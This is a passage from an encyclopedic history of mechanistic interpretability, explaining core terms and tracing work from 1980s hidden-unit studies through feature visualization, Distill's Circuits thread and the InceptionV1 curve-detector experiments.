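# History of the mechanistic interpretability research program

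## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and the terms needed

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts and the numerical connections between them. Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The trained network may label photographs or write essays, but its builders cannot tell from the numbers how it does so.

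Attempts to look inside neural networks go back to the 1980s. The research program now called mechanistic interpretability grew mainly out of work by Chris Olah and his colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI, around 2020, and later Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who is not a neutral source because he runs Anthropic, counts Olah among the first to attempt a systematic program of this kind.

Mechanistic interpretability is usually compared to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to describe the goal, which is to turn a network's detailed computations into algorithms that people can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, June 2022)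 explains why the comparison is useful. There are far too many possible images or sentences to check a network's behavior on all of them. Programmers face the same difficulty with ordinary software and get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's learned numbers are also a finite description, if someone can learn to read them. Olah concluded that the work should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, so nobody should expect short answers. Olah also concluded that researchers must first divide the network's internal state into pieces that make sense separately, just as a programmer must work out which parts of memory hold which variables. Much of the field's history has been a search for those pieces.

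Saliency methods mark which parts of an input mattered to an output, for instance by highlighting the pixels that most affected the label "dog". They don't explain how the network got from those pixels to the label. Rai and colleagues report that researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish their work from such explanations.

The field's boundaries are less settled. Barez and colleagues require a study to examine the network's internals and to support causal claims by changing something inside the network and observing the result. Rai and colleagues include any work that seeks to describe a model's internals, so their definition covers a large body of older research that only observes them. The word "mechanistic" has had four meanings, some of which concern research communities more than methods.

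### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the sum to give a single number, called the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activation changes with the input. A common rule is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative sum into zero.

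Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −4. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2, and the ReLU leaves it at 2. If the second input rises to 2, the sum becomes 2 × 3 − 4 × 2 = −2, and the activation is 0. If the first input measures how much a patch of a photograph looks like whiskers and the second how much it looks like a wheel, the neuron responds to whiskers, and a wheel in the same place suppresses that response. A researcher who knows what the inputs stand for can therefore "read" a positive weight as excitation and a negative weight as inhibition. Neurons in real networks have hundreds or thousands of inputs and usually add a learned constant, the bias, before the ReLU.

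A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, and a network stacks many layers so that later ones compute on the results of earlier ones. "Activation" also means the whole list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. This list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each neuron.

A direction is a fixed weighted sum of a layer's activations. For example, in a layer of two neurons, a direction might weight the first neuron by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. An input that produces activations of 2 and 1 then has a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along this direction, and so does an input that produces 0 and 2.5. Each neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, but the value along the direction is the same, so the direction could represent something that neither neuron represents alone. A single neuron is the direction that gives that neuron a weight of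 1 and all others a weight of 0.

Olah argues that we can expect single neurons to be meaningful, even though a layer has infinitely many directions, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' own axes useful to the computation, much as programmers tend to store one thing per byte when a processor handles memory in bytes. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Parts of a network that only add numbers and multiply them by weights have no privileged basis.

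### Image networks and transformers

The program's early work focused on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The online journal Distill published a series of articles on the network. The organizers of the series judged that a group could study its roughly 10,000 unique neurons. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the image. Each neuron therefore has one activation per image patch. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, such as five by five, with one weight for each relative position. Researchers can draw this grid as a picture. The network's final output is a score for each category it was trained to recognize, including more than a hundred dog breeds.

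Current language models use a different design, the transformer. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the sizes for GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers have often studied GPT-2 Small since then. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. It splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five tokens, for example. It then looks up a starting list of 768 numbers for each token.

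This list is the beginning of the token's residual stream. Every later part of the transformer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each of them does two things in turn:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, a head in GPT-2 computes shares for that token and the ones before it, which add up to one. It then adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by the shares, to the token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on one token's stream at a time. In GPT-2 Small, it turns the stream's 768 numbers into 3,072 neuron activations, then turns those into 768 numbers to add to the stream. With 12 heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers, the model has 144 heads and 36,864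 neurons.

In a simplified account of how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", one head brings information about "Eiffel" to the stream at "Tower", an MLP adds the fact that this landmark is in Paris, and a later head carries that fact to "in", where the model predicts the next token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream by another set of weights to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only two candidate tokens, with logits of 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 88 and 12 percent.

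Each part only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the starting list plus everything that every head and MLP has written. A researcher can therefore split the score for "Paris" into contributions and see how much came from a particular head. The split is not quite exact, because transformers also rescale the stream before each part reads it, a step called layer normalization. Barez and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to treat the rescaling as a fixed factor for the input at hand. The stream's 768 axes have no special standing, since no rule like the ReLU acts on them one by one. Such a rule does act on each neuron inside the MLP, so researchers have found it natural to look for meaning in single MLP neurons but have had to look for directions in the stream.

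### Features, circuits and ways of testing them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. For a photograph it might be "there is a curve here", and for the token "dog" it might be "this is an animal" or "this is a pet".

The definition is loose, and researchers have not agreed on a tighter one. Olah pointed out that if features are properties people can put into words, the definition excludes anything a network represents that people have no words for. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" qualifies as much as "car" does. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that cannot be broken into simpler independent ones, whether or not people understand them. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the behavior associated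 with it. Each definition therefore requires a different test of whether a researcher has found a network's features.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components, with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, a circuit for detecting cars could combine a feature for wheels at the bottom of a patch with a feature for windows at the top. This usage comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), as do the program's three founding claims, which concern features, circuits and their recurrence across networks. In work on transformers, the parts of a circuit are often whole attention heads or MLPs, so the term is broader than it was for image networks.

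A polysemantic neuron responds to several inputs that seem unrelated. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues observed that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that connection is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered separately. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

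A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation means switching off a component, often by setting its activation to zero, and seeing how the output changes. The rest of the network may never receive a zero from that component in normal operation, so the output may get worse because the value is unusual, not because the component is missing. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average activation.

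Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input to test whether that activation causes a behavior. A researcher could run a model on "The Colosseum is in", save one activation, and insert it at the same place when running the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now predicts "Rome", the inserted activation was enough to carry the identity of the landmark.

### The periods of the research

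The periods below overlap because researchers on images and researchers on language worked at the same time for years with little contact. Barez and colleagues begin their history with Geoffrey Hinton and Jeffrey Elman, who studied small networks in the 1980s and early 1990s. The recent studies of neurons they cite include work by Arora and colleagues. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and smaller research organizations such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI and FAR AI.

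| Years | Networks studied | Unit of analysis | Main groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2017 | Small early networks, later recurrent networks (which read text step by step) and image networks | Single neurons and whole-layer activations | University researchers, including Hinton and Elman |
| 2015–2021 | Image networks, chiefly InceptionV1 | Neurons, directions and the circuits between them | OpenAI and other contributors to Distill |
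| 2015–2020 | Recurrent networks, then BERT, an early transformer | Layer activations, attention patterns, neurons | Language-processing researchers, many at universities |
| 2021–2022 | Small transformers | Attention heads, MLP neurons, directions | Anthropic |
| 2022–2023 | GPT-2 Small and toy transformers | Circuits of heads and MLPs | Redwood Research (a nonprofit AI safety laboratory), Nanda |
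| 2022–2024 | Language models up to production size | Entries in a dictionary that a second network, the sparse autoencoder, learns from activations | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| 2025–2026 | Production language models | Learned dictionary entries, linked into a graph for one prompt | Anthropic |
| 2026 | Language models | MLP neurons again | Arora and colleagues, among others |

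## Looking inside neural networks from 1986 to 2017

In the mid-1980s, a training procedure called back-propagation made it practical to train networks with layers between the input and the output. The procedure works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Researchers did not specify what the neurons in the middle layers, called hidden units, should represent. The cognitive scientists who used these networks as models of the mind therefore had to examine the hidden units after training to find out what the networks had learned.

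### Hidden units in three small networks

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same shape and 12 people each. The trees yielded 104 facts of the form "person, relationship, person". The network received the first two terms and had to predict the third.

The network had 24 input units for the first person and 12 for the relationship, and each set fed its own group of 6 hidden units. Those two groups fed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of 6 units and then 24 output units, one for each person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's nationality or generation.

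After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all of them correctly. Hinton then looked at the weights from the 24 inputs representing people to their 6 hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. These properties help to answer the questions. For example, if a person is in the youngest generation and the relationship is "aunt", the answer must be in the middle generation. None of the 6 units encoded the person's sex, probably because words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer.

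Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. The test was small, but the network could not have answered by matching people who had occurred together in training, because these pairs never had. Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each update, so that only weights that reduced the error stayed large. This made the network easier to interpret, and is an early example of changing training for that purpose.

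Single neurons were much less informative in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave the network seven letters at a time and trained it to output the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. A few hidden units had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities.

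The researchers therefore studied the whole layer. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound of "k", they averaged the activation of each of the 80 units over every occurrence in the training words. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar lists of averages first and continues until all of them form one tree. The vowels and consonants separated completely. Vowel pairings tended to group by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by similarity of sound.

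Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated this with three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and the pair could not find units in different networks that did the same job, but the three trees had the same overall structure. They concluded that researchers should look in groups of neurons for what networks have in common. For single neurons, this was an early negative answer to the question of universality, which is whether different networks learn the same features.

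Jeffrey Elman designed a recurrent network that copies its hidden activations after each word and feeds them back in with the next one, so that its response depends on what came before. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he trained a network of this kind with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 computer-generated sentences of two or three words. The vocabulary had 29 words, and the codes for the words contained no information about grammar or meaning.

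Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word and clustered the averages into a tree. The tree separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. He then replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so the word's position must have come from the words before it.

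This dependence on earlier words makes the clusters harder to interpret. In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with warning that averaging could produce such clusters even without learning, because words of the same category occur in similar contexts. The remedy was to cluster individual occurrences and check that those of the same word stay close together.

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, then trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with relative clauses. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", where the main verb must agree with a noun several words back. The direction with the second-most variation tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural.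 The difference lasted through the relative clause and disappeared once the network had read the main verb. Elman pointed out that there was no reason to expect the important directions to line up with single hidden units.

None of these researchers altered a feature they had found to see whether the output changed. Their analyses showed what information the hidden units contained and made it plausible that the networks used it.

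### Extracting rules from recurrent networks

Some researchers wanted to find the rules a recurrent network had learned. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another with each symbol it reads. For example, two states are enough to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s. An automaton seemed a natural way to describe a recurrent network in readable form, because the network also carries a state from symbol to symbol.

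Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained one of Elman's networks on strings from a small automaton and found that it could learn to recognize valid strings perfectly. Its hidden activations contained information about the path each string had taken through the automaton, so they made finer distinctions than the automaton's own states did.

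Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, recovered automata from networks by dividing the range of each hidden unit into a few intervals and treating each combination of intervals as a possible state. They fed in strings, recorded which symbol led from which state to which, and merged states whose differences did not affect the answer. The resulting automata often classified long strings better than the networks they came from, which made them useful for finding the grammar but meant that they did not describe the networks' own errors.

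With 70 hidden units and only two intervals each, the method allows 2⁷⁰ possible states, more than a billion trillion. A network visits only some of them, but the number it visits can still grow quickly. The result also depended on the chosen intervals. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) obtained different automata from the same network, all consistent with its training data, and needed a rule of thumb to choose between them.

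Kolen (1993) made a more basic objection in *Fool's Gold*. Sorting a network's continuous state into a few bins can hide small differences that may grow with each step, so a researcher may extract a tidy automaton from a network that does not work like one. Also, most successes were on small artificial grammars whose correct automaton was already known, whereas natural language had no known automaton to check against.

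Researchers were still extracting automata from recurrent networks in 2018. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) had the network classify chosen strings and revised the automaton whenever the two disagreed, which avoided the need for a fixed grid over the network's states. Barez and colleagues compare the early work to the recent search for circuits in language models.

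### Local, distributed and sparse representations

The early studies took place during a dispute about how networks, and perhaps brains, should represent concepts. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defined the two positions. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit, while in a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts.

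Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed representations generalize automatically. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights also affect its predictions about gorillas if the patterns for the two animals share many active units. With one unit per animal, the weights for gorillas would stay the same, and the designer would have to add another mechanism to spread the knowledge. Elman argued in 1991 that a fixed set of units with assigned meanings is also a poor fit for language, because a designer can't know in advance how many subjects or clauses a sentence will contain.

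Defenders of local representations replied that distributed ones were hard to understand. Page (2000) argued in *Connectionist Modelling in Psychology* that fully distributed models dominated the field and that researchers had underestimated local ones. *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a published reply, went further and said that distributed representations normally could not be interpreted theoretically. Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected that simply assigning meanings to units puts too few constraints on a theory. They preferred to let learning find representations that solve a task and then examine those representations.

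Part of the disagreement comes from combining two questions: whether each concept has its own neuron, and whether each neuron has a meaning that people can state. In Hinton's family-tree network, no hidden unit stood for Colin, one of the people in the trees, but one stood for his generation. The network's representation of people was distributed, yet its units were individually readable. NETtalk shows that the units of a distributed representation are not always readable.

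NETtalk also fell between the two positions in that only about 20 percent of its hidden units were highly active for a given input. A representation is sparse when few of its units are active at once. Bruno Olshausen and David Field made sparsity an explicit goal in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996). They wanted to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles.

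Their method describes each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary:

patch ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training looks for the patterns and coefficients (the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on) that minimize

squared reconstruction error + λ × penalty on nonzero coefficients

The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. With the penalty, the learned patterns became short edges and stripes at particular positions and angles, much like those the cortical cells respond to. Principal component analysis of similar patches instead gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. In a 1997 follow-up, Olshausen and Field used a dictionary with more patterns than the patch has pixels, which is possible because only a few are active at a time. Much later, researchers used sparse autoencoders to apply the same idea to the activations of language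 models.

### Visualizing deep networks

Larger networks made it harder to list a neuron's inputs and read their weights. A neuron in the fifth layer of an image network takes its inputs from other neurons, whose meanings are also unknown. So researchers looked for the images, or parts of images, that activate a neuron.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization, a method for generating an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The method starts from a random image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. The researchers fixed the overall size of the pixel values so that the activation could not grow simply because the image became more intense. On networks trained on handwritten digits and small image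 patches, different starting images usually led to similar results.

Interest grew after 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied activation maximization to a convolutional network's scores for categories like "goose". They maximized the score before the softmax, because the probability after it can also rise when the scores of other categories fall. The paper also introduced a saliency method based on how a small change to each pixel affects a category's score. Google's DeepDream images of 2015 and the feature visualization work published in Distill further developed image optimization.

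In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus found the photographs that most activated a neuron. They then ran the activation backwards through approximate inverses of the network's layers to reconstruct the pattern in the photograph that had caused it. Early layers responded to edges and colors, middle layers to textures, and later layers to dog faces or whole objects.

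Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve AlexNet, a rare early case in which looking inside a network led to a better one. The pictures suggested that AlexNet's first layer sampled the image too coarsely, so they gave it smaller filters (grids of weights) and moved them in smaller steps. The share of images for which the correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell by 1.7 percentage points.

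In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with memory cells that can hold a value over many steps. When they colored each character of a text by the activation of one cell, they found that one cell was active inside quotation marks, another tracked the position in the line, and others followed the nesting of brackets and code. The networks had learned this without being trained to do it. But the researchers found a large portion of the cells hard to interpret.

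### Single neurons or random directions

Most of these studies showed pictures for selected neurons, and readers had to judge whether the pictures had a common theme. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in the same layer. They collected the images that most strongly activated a neuron, then those with the highest value along a random direction. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, such as white flowers or round, spiky shapes. The researchers concluded that the meaning was in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual neurons.

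If they were right, a researcher who labeled neurons one by one was choosing an arbitrary set of directions. But the comparison relied on people looking at a few images, and people are good at finding something that a few images have in common. It also did not measure how often the images for a random direction would share a theme.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a score. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had labeled nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They divided the overlap between the marked areas and a concept's label by the total area covered by either. If the marked areas total 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 150, and 50 are in both, the score is 50 / 200 = 0.25.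 A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold.

To test the claim about directions, the team replaced the axes of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random perpendicular directions. This loses no information, so a classifier can do equally well with the new numbers. If all directions were equally meaningful, the number of distinct concepts detected should have stayed about the same, but it fell by about 80 percent. Neurons therefore matched human concepts much more often than random directions did, at least for the concepts in the data set.

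Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, switched neurons off and measured the loss of accuracy. They found that a neuron's selectivity for one category was a poor guide to its importance to the network.

The rotation test also did not show that neurons were the best directions available, because it compared them only with random ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used labeled images to learn a weighted combination of a layer's neurons for each concept. The combinations usually matched the concepts better than the best single neuron did, and many neurons contributed to several concepts. Their method could find directions only for concepts that were already labeled.

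## Feature visualization, Distill and the Circuits thread, 2015 to 2021

Activation maximization does not depend on labeled concepts, but the early images it produced were hard to interpret. From 2015, a small group at Google worked on making them clearer.

### From DeepDream to pictures of single neurons

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, used the method to generate images for categories such as "banana". The results were poor until they required the images to share simple properties of photographs, such as neighboring pixels having similar values. The images sometimes exposed the network's mistakes. Those for "dumbbell" included a weightlifter's arm, and the researchers suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without one.

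They also started from a photograph and repeatedly changed it to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responded to. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each change made it look more like one and increased the layer's response, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Lower layers produced strokes and ornaments, while higher layers produced whole animals. Two weeks later the group released its code as *DeepDream* (2015), which many people used to make art.

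DeepDream images show what excites a whole layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, adapted the technique to single neurons in InceptionV1. They usually looked for the image x that maximizes the sum of the neuron's activations over all positions in the image:

a₁(x) + a₂(x) + … + aₙ(x)

Instead of generating images, researchers could have searched a collection of photographs for ones that activated a neuron. But a photograph contains many things, any of which might be the cause. Everything in a generated image is there because it raised the activation.

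Maximizing this sum alone gives an image full of fine, meaningless noise that activates the neuron strongly but is unlike anything in real photographs. The researchers did not fully understand why. They thought part of the reason was that some layers skip positions as they move across the image, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the calculated change to each pixel. They also saw a connection with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them.

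The remedy is regularization, which means adding constraints that favor natural-looking images. One way is to subtract a penalty for differences between neighboring pixels:

sum of activations − λ × differences between neighboring pixels

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The differences between neighboring pixels add up to 3 in a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1, but only to 1 in a row with values 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty therefore reduces noise, but it also discourages real edges.

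A second way is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that a pattern that activates the neuron only when every pixel is in the right place no longer works reliably. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. A third way is to train another model on real images and only allow images that it could produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it's hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second model.

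The researchers also represented the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusted the waves instead of the pixels. They scaled the waves so that the fine ones no longer dominated. The pictures became clearer and took shape faster, but the researchers could not tell whether the change ruled out bad images or only led to good ones sooner.

A clear picture can still mislead, because a neuron may respond to several kinds of input and optimization tends to produce just one. The solution was to generate several images together and penalize similarity between them. For each image, the researchers took every pair of neurons in a layer, multiplied the two activations at each position, and added up the products. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, describes the image's textures without recording where they are. The new objective was:

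sum of activations for all the images − λ × similarity between their Gram matrices

A single image generated to activate one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When researchers generated a more varied set of images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, which suggested that it responded mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur. However, the pressure to make images differ can add irrelevant details. Researchers later tested how well such images help people predict a neuron's behavior.

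Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) described the move from DeepDream to single neurons and then to tools that combined several techniques, including feature visualization and attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image or network contributed to an output. Activation atlases followed in 2019. To make them, researchers collected activations from a very large number of image patches, placed similar ones near each other on a map, and generated a picture for the average activation in each small area.

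### Distill and the Clarity team

*Feature Visualization* appeared in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal that Olah edited with Shan Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan. According to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator founded it in March 2017. Its articles could include interactive diagrams, which suited research whose evidence was largely visual. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah discussed the journal as a way to reduce "research debt", his term for the burden of results that nobody has explained well.

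Distill's editors (2018) thought the journal helped the community mainly by giving legitimacy to unusual kinds of research. Because the community was small, editors often knew the authors or were authors themselves, so the journal sometimes brought in an independent editor. Ian Goodfellow took over the review process for *Feature Visualization*.

Olah moved to OpenAI and led its interpretability group, the Clarity team. In 2018 he began tracing neurons back through their weights to see how the network computed them. Gabriel Goh extended this work and found a recurring pattern in which negative weights make a neuron more selective. Nick Cammarata then studied larger circuits and the curve detectors, and Ludwig Schubert studied a less familiar family of neurons. Carter and Michael Petrov built many of the tools. The team also ran OpenAI Microscope, a website where anyone could look up a neuron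 and see generated images and photographs that activated it.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of work. The contributor notes to *Zoom In* describe his first attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

Starting in March 2020, the team published its results in Distill as the Circuits thread, a series of short articles on small groups of neurons. The organizers invited outside experts to add criticism and held discussions in an open chat channel, which had more than 300 members when the article on curve detectors came out and more than 600 by January 2021.

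### The three claims of Zoom In

Olah and colleagues opened the thread with *Zoom In*, which makes three claims:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." Researchers can rigorously study and understand these too.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

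The third claim is universality. Olah and colleagues listed the claims under the heading "Three Speculative Claims" and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's first two are still accepted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong too. They also offered the claims as advice on how to study networks, and acknowledged that other researchers had already proposed versions of the first and third.

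The group based the first claim on thousands of hours spent examining neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, and had concluded that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. Other researchers disagreed, some because they thought that networks relied mainly on texture, or that a neuron that seemed to detect an object was responding to something that often appears with it. Olah and colleagues answered with detailed studies of a few neurons, including detectors for curves and for dog heads.

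The dog heads also provided evidence for the second claim. Over three layers of InceptionV1, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. A later neuron receives positive weights from both and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced separate pathways, since the network could have simply responded to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout.

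The Circuits researchers called their evidence for universality only "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and one other family of neurons, both simple features from early layers, in four well-known image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and had seen some of these features in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects. They also cautioned that two neurons can have similar activations without detecting the same thing, as a fur detector and a dog detector might. Later researchers tested universality more systematically.

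The first two claims could be true even if the third were false, but the research would then have to change. If every network learned different features, researchers could not build one catalogue of features for all of them. They would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those models didn't change every year.

Interpretability had no agreed standard of evidence at the time. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism and making falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. However, a claim about a few neurons explains little about the behavior of the whole network.

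### Testing the curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose neurons that they hoped even skeptics would accept as curve detectors. Most researchers already agreed that the first layer of an image network detects edges, and a curve is only slightly more complicated. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to trace all of their connections.

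The study examined ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Much of the work focused on neuron 379, written 3b:379.

When the team generated images to activate these neurons, the images always showed curves, even when the team penalized similarity between them. But such images show only what activates a neuron most strongly, and a neuron that responds strongly to curves could respond weakly to something else. The team therefore also needed to study how the neurons responded to ordinary photographs.

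Neuron 3b:379 was active in about 11 percent of these cases. Many of the photographs with the highest activations showed clocks, so the photographs alone might have suggested that the neuron detected clocks. The team calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to the activation and generated images from those contributions, which showed the curved edge of the clock. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The strongest activations came mostly from curves, and the most negative input sums came mostly from curves bending the opposite way.

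The result was less clear for weak activations, which are far more common. Most of the patches Cammarata had classified as curves probably came from cases where the neuron was weakly active or inactive. The team thought this was partly because labeling errors matter more when there are so many weak cases. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata could no longer be sure whether he was seeing a faint one.

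The team then weighted each case by the size of its activation, since a barely active neuron has little effect on later layers. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 90 patches and 30 on 10 patches. The 10 patches supply 300 of the total of 390, or 77 percent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55 percent of the total for 3b:379. This supports the description of it as a curve detector, but the other 45 percent came from patches in other categories. The team attributed that share to mislabeled images and noise.

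The other tests were more controlled. The researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector and found that as its activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. They also drew thousands of curves by computer, varying the orientation and radius. Some of these simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, far higher than almost any natural image did. Changing the color or brightness made little difference. When the researchers drew angles instead, the neurons responded weakly if one side lined up with the preferred curve, and more strongly as the researchers rounded the corner.

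These experiments also showed that tiny changes in a drawn curve could greatly change a neuron's activation. The ten neurons left gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons, which respond to two separate orientations, helped fill these gaps.

### The curve circuit and its hand-built replacement

The early evidence that these neurons detect curves came from their activations, and the team could then check it against the weights. The neurons in 3b take much of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the previous layer, 3a. The team drew the five-by-five grids of weights between the two layers as pictures.

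If an earlier detector has the same orientation as the later one, the positive weights in the grid form a curve of that orientation, so small pieces of the right curve in the right places make the later neuron more active. If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so pieces that bend the wrong way suppress the later neuron.

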